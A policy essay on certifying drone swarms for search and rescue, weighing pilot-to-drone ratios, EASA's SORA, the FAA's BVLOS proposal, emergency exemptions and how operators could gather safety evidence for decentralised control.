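Any standard for the number of drones per person will need evidence about people as well as machines. Researchers, companies and the armed forces share such evidence in groups such as the NASA-sponsored working group that met at Langley. In a delivery study presented there, pilots' awareness fell when they faced two conflicts at once, which suggests that a standard should base the number of drones on how many can need help at the same time.

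A limit of, say, ten drones per pilot would determine how many people must be on duty, but not whether the drones may divide up a forest search among themselves while out of contact. EASA has promised to cover collisions between drones in a later version of SORA, which is the closest thing to a standard in preparation on that question.

### What a ten-drone search could satisfy today

| Demand | What the swarm can offer | Is there an accepted method? |
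|---|---|---|
| Little danger to people below | Small drones over few people | Yes, SORA's ground risk class |
| Staying inside the permitted area | A virtual fence on each drone, which needs no radio | Yes, for each drone separately |
| Avoiding crewed aircraft | A receiver on every drone for aircraft that broadcast their position | Partly, because some aircraft do not broadcast |
| A safe response to a lost link | Flying home or landing | Yes for one drone, but not for ten arriving together |
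| Separation between the swarm's drones | Assigned heights, barrier functions or collision checks | No, only EASA's expectation of a strategy |
| Coping with a common cause | Automatic wind limits, separate landing sites | No, the operator and the authority agree on an approach |
| Continuing the search without the crew | Auctions and shared maps | No |

The swarm best meets the requirements that each drone can meet alone, such as the virtual fence. However, jamming satellite positioning would disable all ten drones' fences at once.

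Every drone would need its own receiver to avoid helicopters, because a drone that learned of them only from the ground station would lose that information if the link failed. Receivers would not be enough under the American proposal. Drones would give way to aircraft that broadcast their position, but crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to drones in some circumstances. A helicopter pilot flying low over trees would have little chance of seeing a quadcopter 45 centimetres across. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026, and a later report by the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding such collisions, according to Ryan.

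The last row of the table gives the reason for using a decentralised swarm. An operator can include proofs and simulations of the auctions in the application, but the authority has no agreed standard for judging them. The operator might do better to request a limited version first. For example, a drone that lost the ground station could continue for five minutes inside the authorised area while in contact with at least one neighbour, and would otherwise fly home at its own height. The evidence would then have to cover five minutes of independent flight rather than twenty-five.

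### Exemptions for emergencies

The EU's main aviation safety regulation, from 2018, does not apply to search and rescue, police or firefighting flights under a member state's control unless that state chooses to apply it. National governments set the conditions for these flights, so a police force may be able to fly a swarm without using SORA, while a company flying the same drones for its own purposes could not. The hazards remain, so a government that uses the exemption still has to decide how much evidence to require.

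American agencies can ask the FAA for faster approval of emergency flights. In April 2026, the FAA (2026) also set out four considerations for when it would use the quicker Section 927 waiver instead of a traditional exemption. One is minimal impact on the public. Another is high-value limited use, for which PolicyRisk's automated summary, *FAA Eases Drone Rules with Faster Waiver Process Rollout*, gives disaster relief and search and rescue as examples. According to the summary, the safety analysis is the same as for an exemption. A rescue service could therefore get an answer sooner, but would need the same evidence that its swarm was safe.

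A service that waits for an emergency before applying will rarely have this evidence. It should collect the evidence before the season starts and have an agreement that covers the types of terrain where the swarm may fly. Under EASA's method, an operator with sound procedures for defining its flight areas and safety margins can similarly seek an authorisation that is not tied to one location. The CAA is stricter about BVLOS flights and requires the authorisation to name the specific areas.

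### Should the evidence come first?

People who want looser rules argue that the present system keeps useful drones on the ground. Lisa Ellman of the Commercial Drone Alliance, an industry group, says that applying rules written for crewed aircraft to drones is "placing an artificial ceiling on innovation". FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, which quotes Ellman, also cites an estimate that only about 240 American operators have permission to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), public safety agencies warned that the proposal's country-of-origin requirements would exclude the vast majority of drones now in use. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects Part 108 to transform emergency response if the FAA gets the safety architecture right.

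Pilots' organisations want more protection first. Jack Daleo reports in FLYING that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association and the Air Line Pilots Association fear the proposal raises the risk to crewed aircraft. In January 2025, a drone punched a hole in a plane that was fighting wildfires in California. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told FLYING that this collision showed why the new rule was needed. Such a collision can also lead to deaths by taking a rescue aircraft out of service, even if nobody on board is hurt.

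The argument about saving lives is strongest for several drones under one pilot. At Titan's ratio of four drones to a pilot, three pilots could supervise the ten-drone search, and the search would lose only the drones' ability to carry on when the links fail. Waiting for better evidence about decentralised control would therefore do little harm to searches in open country. It would do more harm in steep valleys and after earthquakes, where links fail often and a swarm that turns back each time would hardly search at all.

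Nobody has yet shown in a real rescue that a decentralised swarm would do better, so regulators can reasonably ask for evidence first, provided that they give operators a way to collect it. For small drones, land that the operator has closed to the public falls into ground risk class 1, the lowest. An operator could fly ten drones over such land and cut the links on purpose. If there were no accidents, 720 flights could show a rate below one accident per 1,000 drone hours with broken links, and 7,200 could show a rate below one per 1,000 swarm hours.
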